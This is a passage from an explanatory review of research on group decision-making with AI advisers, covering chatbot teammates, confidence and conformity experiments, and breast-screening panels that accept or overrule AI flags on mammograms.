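Psychologists use a task called a "hidden profile" to study situations like the one on the ward, where only the newest doctor had read the blood result. In this task, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling what each knows separately. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 81 teams of students, who had to choose the best of four candidates for a pilot's job.

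The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Everyone on a team was told all of Gamma's bad points, but most of the good ones were told to only some members. Twenty-five teams of three people worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three could consult a chatbot, running on GPT-3.5, that had all the facts and recommended Gamma. In the last 28 teams, the chatbot replaced one of the three people, had only that person's share of the facts, and recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers did not tell teams how many of the facts the chatbot had.

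| | People only | Chatbot with all the facts | Chatbot with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Mentioned facts that not everyone had | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted the chatbot's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

The teams distinguished good advice from bad better than the online groups had, probably because members had facts of their own to check the chatbot's against. The 41% figure also overstates how often the partly informed chatbot changed anyone's mind, since many members had preferred one of the wrong candidates from the start.

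More than half of the teams with the partly informed chatbot rejected its wrong recommendation, yet these teams chose Gamma, the right candidate, no more often than teams without AI. They repeatedly asked the chatbot for its facts, discussed them at length and questioned them, then mostly chose a candidate that one member had favoured beforehand. Counting overrides alone would therefore make these teams' decisions look much better than they were.

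In the experiment, teams rarely chose the correct option, Gamma, unless a member had preferred it before the discussion. Having such a member did not guarantee the correct choice, even among students of equal rank. The paper's test statistics imply that 11 of the 25 teams without AI had a member who initially preferred Gamma, and six of those 11 chose it, compared with one of the other 14. With the partly informed chatbot, 11 of 28 teams had such a member, and eight of those 11 chose Gamma, compared with none of the other 17.

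The fully informed chatbot removed that dependence. Its teams often chose Gamma even when hardly anyone had favoured it beforehand, so the chatbot was in effect a successful dissenter. Its advantages over a junior doctor included having every relevant fact and facing no repercussions for disagreeing. Because it was always right, the experiment cannot show whether teams would have resisted a chatbot that seemed just as well informed but was wrong.

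Differences in team size also weaken the comparison between the two chatbots. Teams with the partly informed chatbot had two people instead of three, so one person's preference could more easily determine the team's decision. In any case, the difference between eight in 11 and six in 11 is too small to suggest that the chatbot helped members who were right.

### How an AI teammate changes the conversation

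An AI that gives no advice on a disputed point can still affect dissent if its presence changes how people talk to one another. Nixon and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026. Graffius (2026) describes the experiment in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Sixteen teams of two undergraduates and an AI, and 17 teams of three undergraduates, spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, played a teammate called Clever Lamarr.

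The AI talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. People in teams with the AI responded less to one another than people in all-human teams did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

The loss of responsiveness may matter most for a dissenter, because a doubt that gets no reply is easy to drop and a long message from the AI can push it off the screen. This is an inference, since the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality and did not test whether objections changed decisions. Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, points out that the AI teams had two people and the others three, so some of the difference may come from having one fewer person to talk to. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its talking made students feel less valued,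 and a quieter AI with a defined role might do no harm.

*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compared teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people. Members took turns about equally often in both, but the number of words was more uneven in the teams with an AI. The AI often expressed agreement with people, who rarely agreed with it in return and directly acknowledged only one another. An AI that agrees this freely could give almost any panel member something to cite. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in all-human teams talked more often and for longer than people in teams with an AI. The gap was visible as the task became harder, when a colleague's warning is likely to be most useful.

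Evidence from workplaces is more reassuring. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no significant association between software teams' adoption of AI and how often their members coordinated with one another. Teams that had adopted more AI also reported less fragmented communication and fewer unhealthy interactions. These are correlations, and well-run teams may adopt AI sooner. Software developers usually use AI as a tool and already know their colleagues, whereas the students met one another and a talkative AI at the same time. A review panel that reads an AI's output on a screen and then discusses it is probably more like the developers than the students.

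### Credit and blame

Panel members can share responsibility with a machine as well as with one another. Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide the credit for each correct prediction, and the responsibility for each incorrect one, among themselves, any teammates and the AI. Relative to an equal share, group members gave themselves less credit for correct predictions than individuals did, and gave the AI more. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how they assigned responsibility for incorrect predictions.

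The researchers measured credit against an equal share, which was half for a person working alone with the AI and a third for a group member, because they counted teammates as a third party. Before this adjustment, individuals took about 55% of the credit for correct decisions and gave the AI about 45%, while group members took about 34% and gave the AI about 32%. Groups therefore credited the AI more only after the adjustment, but each person's own share was lower in groups with or without it.

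Working with an AI instead of a human colleague seems to have the opposite effect. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants, who read about a bank employee and a teammate whose joint work on loans had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to act otherwise.

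A reviewer who shares a decision only with a machine may therefore feel responsible for any error, which could be a reason to speak up. But the participants were judging an imagined failure after the fact, in a team with only one human. On a panel, people could assign the responsibility they withhold from the AI to whichever colleague seems freest to decide, and a junior reviewer may well think that is the consultant.

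## Experiments on confidence, power and having an ally

The groups that predicted reoffending seemed to reject the AI's answer mainly when one member felt strongly that it was wrong. Following the most confident person is a good policy if confident people are usually right. Psychologists have tested when this is true, using tasks that are much simpler than a ward round and have known right answers, so they can measure each person's ability.

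### When sharing confidence helps

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two very brief displays of striped patches. In one display, one patch stood out slightly, and each person decided privately which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then learned whether it was right. In the first experiment, the partners in each of the 15 pairs had similar ability, and the pairs did better than their better member did alone.

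Pairs outperformed their better member only when they could talk. In another experiment, 14 pairs could see only each other's choices, and the computer picked one member at random to settle each disagreement. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer every time and could have worked out whom to trust. Another 11 pairs talked but never learned the right answers, and they still outperformed their better member. An arbitrator who sees only one "approve" and one "reject" has as little information as the pairs who couldn't talk.

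The results fitted a model in which people tell each other how confident they are. Confidence here is roughly the strength of what a person saw divided by the noise in their perception. The pair adds its members' confidence, counting opposite answers against each other, and chooses the answer with more confidence behind it. If the members' sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. The sum is divided by √2 because each person's report contains the same amount of random noise, however skilled they are, and adding two independent reports multiplies the noise by √2.

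The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker member is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the better one. Below that, the weaker member adds more noise than information, even if both are honest about how sure they feel. If members could instead share what they saw and how reliable it was, they could give the noisier view less weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.

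The next table converts the formulas into accuracy, for cases that the better member gets right 80% of the time.

| Weaker member alone | Pair tosses a coin over disagreements | Pair shares confidence | Pair shares the evidence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| 72% | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 63% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| 57% | 68% | 76% | 80% |

Bahrami and colleagues tested unequal pairs by secretly adding visual noise to one member's display. These pairs showed no reliable benefit from working together. When one member was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better member alone. The researchers conclude that people of very different ability should rely entirely on the better one.

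That advice would be dangerous on the ward, where the newest doctor has seen the blood result and the consultant hasn't. If the junior says only that they are fairly sure the dose is wrong, the consultant has to guess how far to trust that judgement. Opening the blood result on the screen lets the consultant weigh the evidence directly.

### When confidence misleads

The benefit of deciding together depends on confidence tracking accuracy. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced this benefit without any conversation by taking the more confident person's answer. But Koriat's work also found that people keep relying on confidence when the more confident person is more likely to be wrong, and two heads then do worse than one. This could easily happen when an AI error looks right to most people, because the most confident reviewer may be the one who finds it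 most convincing.

*Does interaction matter?* compared discussion in pairs with a rule of always following the more confident member. The rule was as accurate as discussion when the two members were almost equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't, because people who talk also judge whether each other's confidence is justified.

Confident people can nevertheless gain more influence than their accuracy justifies. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research in which confident members often dominated discussion and swayed the final decision more than less confident members. It also cites work in which overconfident pairs made more additional errors than well-calibrated or underconfident ones. Kennedy and colleagues found in 2013 that overconfident people kept a higher status even after others had clear information about their actual performance.

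Groups can also give too much weight to their weaker members. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, had 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China do a similar visual task in pairs. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much they differed in competence, even when the researchers told them how large the gap was or paid them for joint accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a hard decision. It adds that members of small groups tend to match one another's displayed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

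Mahmoodi and colleagues studied equality bias in pairs without ranks, so their work doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence on rank. On the ward, weighting all opinions equally would give the newest doctor more say than many juniors get. That would still be too little if only that doctor knew about the patient's kidneys, but too much for a junior whose worry was vague and unfounded.

Panel members could write down how sure they are, but this doesn't fully replace a discussion. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) measured how confident students usually were, then asked 105 pairs of them general-knowledge questions. In one condition, students saw their partner's answer and confidence rating before answering again alone. In another, they talked and had to agree. Pairs with at least one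 habitually confident member gained about 10 percentage points in accuracy from talking, but only about 5 from seeing their partner's answer and rating. Pairs of two less confident students gained about 7 points from talking and 9 from seeing the answer and rating, a difference that could be due to chance.

Each condition had ten questions, so a gain of 10 points is one more right answer. Blanchard and colleagues urge caution because the accuracy scores were not very reliable. The requirement to agree may also have helped, by making confident people reconsider answers they would otherwise have kept. In earlier work they cite, the less confident partner's confidence usually rose by more than the other partner's fell. A pair can therefore finish a discussion with more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

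### Confidence borrowed from an AI

An AI output may come with a confidence score, which can change how sure a reviewer feels. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence. The effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. It was smaller when people learned straight away whether each decision was right, but few review panels get such quick feedback. In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate.

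If reviewers take on the AI's confidence, their colleagues can no longer treat the reviewers' confidence as a sign of separate knowledge. For example, a consultant may be 65% sure, before seeing any AI output, that a dose is right, while a junior is 75% sure that it is wrong. An AI that is right 80% of the time then recommends the dose. If the starting odds are even and the three opinions are independent, the odds that the dose is right are (65/35) × (25/75) × (80/20), or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

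If both doctors adjust their views to the AI before they speak, the consultant becomes 88% sure that the dose is right, and the junior, who had doubted it, now thinks it 57% likely to be right. Nobody on the panel sounds like a dissenter any more. A colleague who combines the two statements as if they were separate judgements will count the AI's opinion twice and put the probability at 91%. The apparent risk of error falls from 29% to 9%.

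This is the same double counting as with a copied approval, except that here each doctor has reasoned correctly.

### Leaders who feel powerful

A junior also needs enough time to speak. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three studies of how a leader's sense of power affects a team. Leaders who felt more powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse as a result. The harm appeared only when the person was formally the leader, which fits the researchers' explanation that teammates let a formal leader dominate.

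Rank and the feeling of power are therefore partly separate, since two leaders with the same title can differ widely in how much they let others speak. On the ward, a consultant who spends the discussion justifying the dose may never hear about the blood result, even without meaning to silence anyone. *Making better decisions in groups* notes that groups can mistake talkative members for experts, so talking a lot may also bring undeserved authority.

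Other researchers need to replicate these findings. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers. Gino has denied misconduct, and the investigation did not cover this paper. None of the teams in the paper used an AI system, so the results don't establish whether an AI that agrees with leaders makes them feel more powerful. A consultant who has just seen an AI system confirm a dose may well see less reason to ask what anyone else thinks.

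### What one ally changes

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* notes that participants went along with the group in 37% of those trials on average.

Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer as they did against a unanimous group. Participants' errors fell to 9% even when the other dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. On the ward, the registrar might therefore help the newest doctor by questioning the AI's dose for a different reason, or even a mistaken one.

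In one variation, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and participants' errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room with an excuse. A registrar who backs the junior in the corridor and then agrees with the consultant in the meeting might leave the junior no better off than if the registrar had said nothing.

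The lines were easy to judge, so most participants who conformed had good evidence that the group was wrong. A junior reviewing an AI output often has weaker evidence, so an ally may also help by giving them a reason to trust their doubts.

### Several AI advisers at once

Two experiments published in 2026 replaced the human group in Asch's experiments with machines. For *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people in Japan made yes-or-no predictions about a person's income, a defendant's reoffending, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases from one of these tasks. They gave their own answer first, then saw predictions with short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases, though not always the same ones.

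People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on income (about 74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The more important result for dissent is how often people switched to the AIs' majority answer when their own first answer differed from it. The table shows these rates for three advisers.

| Task | All three AIs agreed: switched when AIs were right | All three AIs agreed: switched when AIs were wrong | One AI dissented: switched when majority was right | One AI dissented: switched when majority was wrong |
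|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People who started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one, compared with 60% to 75% when one AI dissented. This fits Asch's finding that having an ally reduces conformity, since the dissenting AI agreed with the participant.

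But people also resisted good advice more when one AI dissented. On the income task, the share who switched to a right answer fell from 90% to 46%. On all three tasks, whether or not one AI dissented, people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, and sometimes more often. The dissenting AI made people more confident about sticking to their own answers, but hardly any better at telling which answers to stick to. If a panel adds a second AI system to catch the first one's errors, its members may also override right outputs more often.

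The dissent was also not random, because the AIs split when their prediction methods gave different answers to a case. Those cases may have looked more doubtful to people too. On income and dating, people were already less sure of their first answers in split cases. A cleaner test would show everyone the same case and vary whether one adviser dissents.

When one of five advisers dissented, switching fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The fall on the income task was smaller and could have been due to chance. A three-to-two split reduced switching further but left people no more accurate than before they saw any advice, perhaps because they no longer knew what to make of the advice.

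On a scale from 0 to 6, participants with three AI advisers became about 0.4 to 0.5 points more confident after unanimous advice and about 0.2 points less confident after split advice. They reported little pressure, with average ratings below 2 out of 6, although one participant wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". The AIs probably influenced people mainly because people took agreement as a sign of being right. Giving the AIs human faces and names did not make people rely on them more.

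In the other experiment, *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three AI agents running on GPT-4o. They discussed one question of preference and one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of its four rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to face three opponents, one opponent and two supporters, or one opponent and two supporters that later switched sides.

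On preferences, the arrangement made little difference. On factual claims, the researchers' model implies the following average changes over the four rounds.

| Agents' positions | Size of opinion change, in either direction | Net movement away from first opinion | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 31 | 12 | 16 |
| One opposes, two support | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Supporters defect one by one | 18 | 3 | 20 |

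Unanimous opposition produced the largest changes of opinion, and they began early. But some people hardened their views, so the net movement was about the same as with a single opponent. Under unanimous opposition, 46% of people changed sides at least once, compared with 26% with one opponent and 37% when supporters defected. These differences could be due to chance.

The result for confidence is weaker than a short companion paper suggests. The summary of *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) states that majority consensus "inflates confidence". People who faced three opponents did become more confident, but so did the other two groups, and the full results show no reliable difference between the first group's net gain and that of either other group. The only clear difference at the end was that people whose supporters defected were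 more confident than people whose supporters stayed.

Asch's participants gave way once their partner changed sides, but Lee and Lee's participants moved least when their supporters defected. Unexplained switching made some of them suspicious. Others thought unanimous agents looked "coordinated or scripted", and some dismissed agents who supported them as "yes-men". People seem to discount agreement when they can see that it may be automatic. On a ward, though, it may be impossible to tell whether a consultant who agrees with the AI's dose reached it independently.

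The agents opposed whatever the participant believed, so they were sometimes right. The experiment therefore measures persuasion, and participants who changed their opinion may have been either correcting a mistake or relying too much on the agents.

### Facing a consultant and an AI together

The number of opponents could matter a great deal to the newest doctor. Asch found that a single opponent hardly affected participants. With two opponents, participants gave the wrong answer in 13.6% of trials, and with three, in 31.8%. If people react to an AI as they would to another person in the room, a doctor who disagrees with the consultant faces two opponents instead of one when the AI endorses the consultant's view.

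An AI may put less pressure on people than a human opponent would, though. It can't write someone a bad reference or hold a disagreement against them later, and the low pressure ratings in the Japanese experiment suggest that people don't much mind contradicting it. The AI may mostly make the junior less sure of being right, while the personal risk comes from contradicting the consultant.

The AI could also be the junior's ally. The experiments with several AI advisers suggest that a machine's support helps people keep a minority view, but the majority in those experiments also consisted of machines. An AI's support might help less when the junior disagrees with a consultant whose approval they need.

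Participants in these AI experiments always made their own decisions, so they only had to resist the advisers to succeed. A junior panel member who resists must also speak up and change a decision that others control. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether people keep their doubts, but not about whether anyone else hears those doubts or acts on them.

None of the experiments described here varied both whose view the AI's output matched and who held rank. A study that did so would need to assign rank at random, because senior doctors usually have both more knowledge and more power, and the effects of the two are hard to separate when ranks are real. Researchers could give two strangers different evidence about the same case and randomly choose one to have the final say and control the other's bonus. The AI's output could then match the leader's view in some cases and the subordinate's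 in others, and be right equally often either way.

The researchers would record each person's private judgement before the discussion, whether the subordinate objected, and what the leader decided. They could then see whether the AI's support helps a leader more than it helps a subordinate. The experiment would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size. Pairs of strangers would also have no shared history or future, so even with a large bonus at stake, a subordinate might fear the leader less than a junior doctor fears a consultant.

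## Records of breast-screening panels that review AI findings

In breast screening, experienced colleagues review real mammograms (breast X-rays), and in several recent studies a panel had to accept or reject an AI system's findings. An experiment that assigned rank at random would probably have to use strangers and an invented task instead.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes double reading as the European standard. Two readers each flag a mammogram as suspicious or clear it. If both clear it, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, and in some places also when both flag it, one or more further readers decide whether to recall her for more tests.

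When an AI system is one of the readers of a mammogram and two or more people decide together whether to recall the woman, those people are a panel reviewing an AI output. They can override the AI by not recalling a woman it flagged or by recalling a woman it cleared.

A reader who suspects cancer only has to record the suspicion for the case to get a further look. But the panel may still dismiss it, and the reader may not be present to defend it.

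### Flags from radiologists and flags from AI

The ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI system to the usual two radiologists at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's decision or the AI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged it, two radiologists discussed it. The hospital chose them by availability, so they were not necessarily the original readers.

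The panels could tell who had flagged a case. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), the trial's main paper, reports that panels saw the AI's score for every case and an outline of anything it had marked. It also suggests that panels were reluctant to recall women whom only the AI had flagged, "knowing that two colleagues have already reviewed the images" and found nothing.

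A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, March 2025), compared the panels' decisions for each combination of flags. It covered 54,991 women, of whom 5,489 had a flagged mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Panel recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found among all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0% |
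| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the published counts. They are minimums because women the panel did not recall had no further tests that could have found a cancer.

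The two radiologists had disagreed in 2,490 of these cases. Panels recalled 14.2% of the women when the AI agreed with the radiologist who had cleared the mammogram, and 38.6% when it agreed with the one who had flagged it. The AI's agreement that a mammogram is suspicious thus appears to make recall nearly three times as likely.

But the mammograms the AI flagged were very different from those it didn't. Panels found cancer in 9.7% of the flagged cases and 0.5% of the others. An AI system that detects cancer well will flag the mammograms that look worse, and the panels were looking at the same mammograms. A panel that ignored the AI would probably still have recalled more of the women the AI flagged. To measure the AI's influence, the researchers would have had to hide its result from some panels at random.

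Other comparisons suggest that panels gave the AI's findings less weight than a colleague's. A flag from one radiologist alone led to a recall three times as often as a flag from the AI alone, although the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Panels also recalled more women when two radiologists agreed than when a radiologist and the AI agreed, although cancer was found about seven times as often in the second group. The pattern was similar for invasive cancers alone, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. If the panels did underrate the AI, they made the opposite error to the online groups that followed a wrong algorithm more often than individuals did.

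Panels also recalled 623 women whom the AI had cleared, and 18 of them had cancer. By a simple count, the other 605 overrides were mistaken, and they caused worry and extra tests, but the 18 women would not have been diagnosed if the AI had made the final decision.

### Distrust of the AI, or fainter signs of cancer

A panel can recall a smaller share of the AI's cases than of a radiologist's, and find cancer in a larger share of those it recalls, without holding the AI to a higher standard. Suppose a panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer looks higher than 2%, whoever flagged her. Of every 100 mammograms flagged only by the AI, 5 suggest a 22% chance of cancer, while 14 of every 100 flagged only by one radiologist suggest a 3.4% chance. The rest suggest almost none. The panel would recall 5% of the AI's cases and find cancer in 22% of those women, compared with 14% and 3.4% for the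 radiologist's cases. These are almost exactly the Stockholm figures. A double standard would show up in the panel's decisions on borderline cases, which these averages don't show separately.

Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the mammograms flagged by AI may simply contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*).

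An experiment in Strasbourg came closer to separating the two explanations. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists each review the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. An earlier reader, either an AI system or a radiologist, had already marked anything suspicious with boxes that looked the same in both cases. The researchers randomly assigned which type of reader had made the marks and whether the reviewer knew which it was.

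Reviewers dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI and none from a radiologist. In seven of the 13 cases the reviewer knew the flag came from the AI, and in six the reviewer did not. If distrust of machines were the main cause, the dismissals should have happened mainly when the reviewer knew. The cancers were more likely dismissed because they were hard to see, since most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out some distrust as well.

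Reviewers were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a radiologist's. For equally accurate earlier readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI. This may partly reflect the kinds of mistakes the AI made. Reviewers removed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. Telling reviewers whether a human or the AI had made the earlier reading raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

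The reviewers worked alone and had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and more than a third of the women had cancer, so their correction rates would not apply to a working panel. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that prejudice against AI explains the low recall rate in Stockholm.

An AI result can also lead readers to drop a correct suspicion. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, put 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, through double reading and a panel discussion. Six weeks later the same radiologists repeated this with the AI's results on screen. They recalled 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, and cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught without the AI and caught 16 that they had missed without it. After seeing the AI's results,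 individual readers changed their assessment from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only 6 times.

The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Half the women on this list had cancer, so the readers were right to flag cases more readily than the AI did, but seeing its results moved them back towards a threshold that did not suit the list. Timing may also matter, because these radiologists saw the AI's result before committing themselves, whereas in Stockholm both radiologists' flags were already on record when the panel saw it. That could help explain why the Stockholm panels still recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared. Only three radiologists read the list, and two of them were authors of the study, so others might react differently.

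### Cancers that arbitration dismissed

A British study with years of follow-up shows how many women with cancer the panels sent home, which the Stockholm figures do not. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) analysed past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round.

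The researchers compared two versions of double reading. One used the decisions of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. The other, the AI arm, kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the decision of an AI system built by Google. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers made a new decision. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, in pairs that depended mostly on who was working at the time.

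Each pair looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if any, before seeing any earlier opinion. In the AI arm, they then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion at the same time. They therefore had a chance to form their own view first, as recommended on the basis of the herding models, although the pair may already have influenced each other while looking at the screen together.

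Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the process recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. The "before" columns count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
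| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Recalled, of 371 women whose cancer appeared later | 51 | 21 | 124 | 31 |

Sensitivity is low throughout because about half of the cancers came to light only after the original screening.

In the AI arm, arbitration prevented the recall of roughly 3,900 women without cancer and 117 women with it, or one woman with cancer for every 33 without. Before arbitration, the AI arm had picked out 73 more of the women with later cancers than the two people had. Arbitration reduced that difference to 10.

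The pairs overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 13 for cancers that the original screening had found and 80 for cancers that appeared later. Most of their overrides were right, however, because they also overruled 2,307 (74%) of the AI's 3,124 wrong recalls.

The AI had flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, about 105 women in total. The pairs overruled the flags for 80 of these women, or about three-quarters, which is close to the rate at which they overruled wrong flags. For the cancers that were hardest to see, arbitration seems to have reduced recalls without distinguishing correct flags from wrong ones.

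However, some of those flags were right only by luck. Warren and colleagues could check the location in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 36, the AI had marked only places where there was no cancer. A pair that found nothing there and cleared the woman had judged the marked places correctly, and recalling her might not have led anyone to the tumour. In another 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, in 20 it had marked the cancer and other areas, and in four it had marked one of the woman's cancers but missed another. The pairs therefore overruled a flag that correctly marked a cancer in 48 of the 84 cases.

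The AI's extra false marks may have distracted the reviewers. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers but about half of the AI arm's arbitrated cases. The AI did not use them, so a pair of reviewers who saw no change since the last screening had a reasonable ground for overruling it. That would usually be good practice, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same on mammograms taken three years apart.

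In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. This fits the Stockholm researchers' view that radiologists discount AI, but the readers' low trust may also have been reasonable, because the system's recalls were usually wrong.

Panels also dismiss cancers that human readers have flagged. With two human readers, arbitration cleared 30 of the 51 women (59%) whom either reader had flagged and who were later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 75% in the AI arm. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that panels in a Swiss programme had already discussed 26.1% of the women who later developed interval cancers. The panels had investigated about half of those women further without finding cancer and cleared the rest.

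The London readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient's care, which may have made them more or less careful than usual. They also had more cases to arbitrate when the AI was a reader, 2.4 times as many at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. In a working service, the extra cases could lead to longer lists and less discussion of each woman's case, a problem also seen in cancer meetings.

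### Three ways to bring an AI flag to a panel

Two studies published in 2026 tested other arrangements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which kept the AI's results hidden until routine reading, including any arbitration, was over. If the AI had flagged a woman whom the readers had decided not to recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks in front of them. The AI could not influence the original readers, but to act on its flag, the senior readers had to overrule a decision their colleagues had already made.

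Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in a German screening unit. Cases flagged by the AI or by radiologists went to the same meeting, where two readers and a programme director could see the AI's result when they decided. Subtracting the results for two readers from those for two readers plus AI gives the cases that only the AI flagged.

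| | Stockholm | Aberdeen | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Two radiologists | Two or three senior readers | Two readers and a programme director |
| When the AI's flag reached a panel | With the radiologists' flags | After a decision not to recall | With the readers' flags |
| AI flags without a human recall or flag | 1,886 | 1,345 | 861 |
| Panel recalled | 4.6% | 4.1% | 17% |
| Cancers found | 19 | 11 | 10 |
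| Cancers per 100 AI flags | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The German panels recalled about four times the share of these women that the other panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the Stockholm panels had been dismissing many visible cancers because they distrusted the AI, a more receptive panel should have found noticeably more. This evidence is weak because it rests on a handful of cancers and compares different AI systems, thresholds and populations. None of the three studies has yet counted the cancers that later appeared in women the panels did not recall, though Dembrower and colleagues planned a follow-up to do so.

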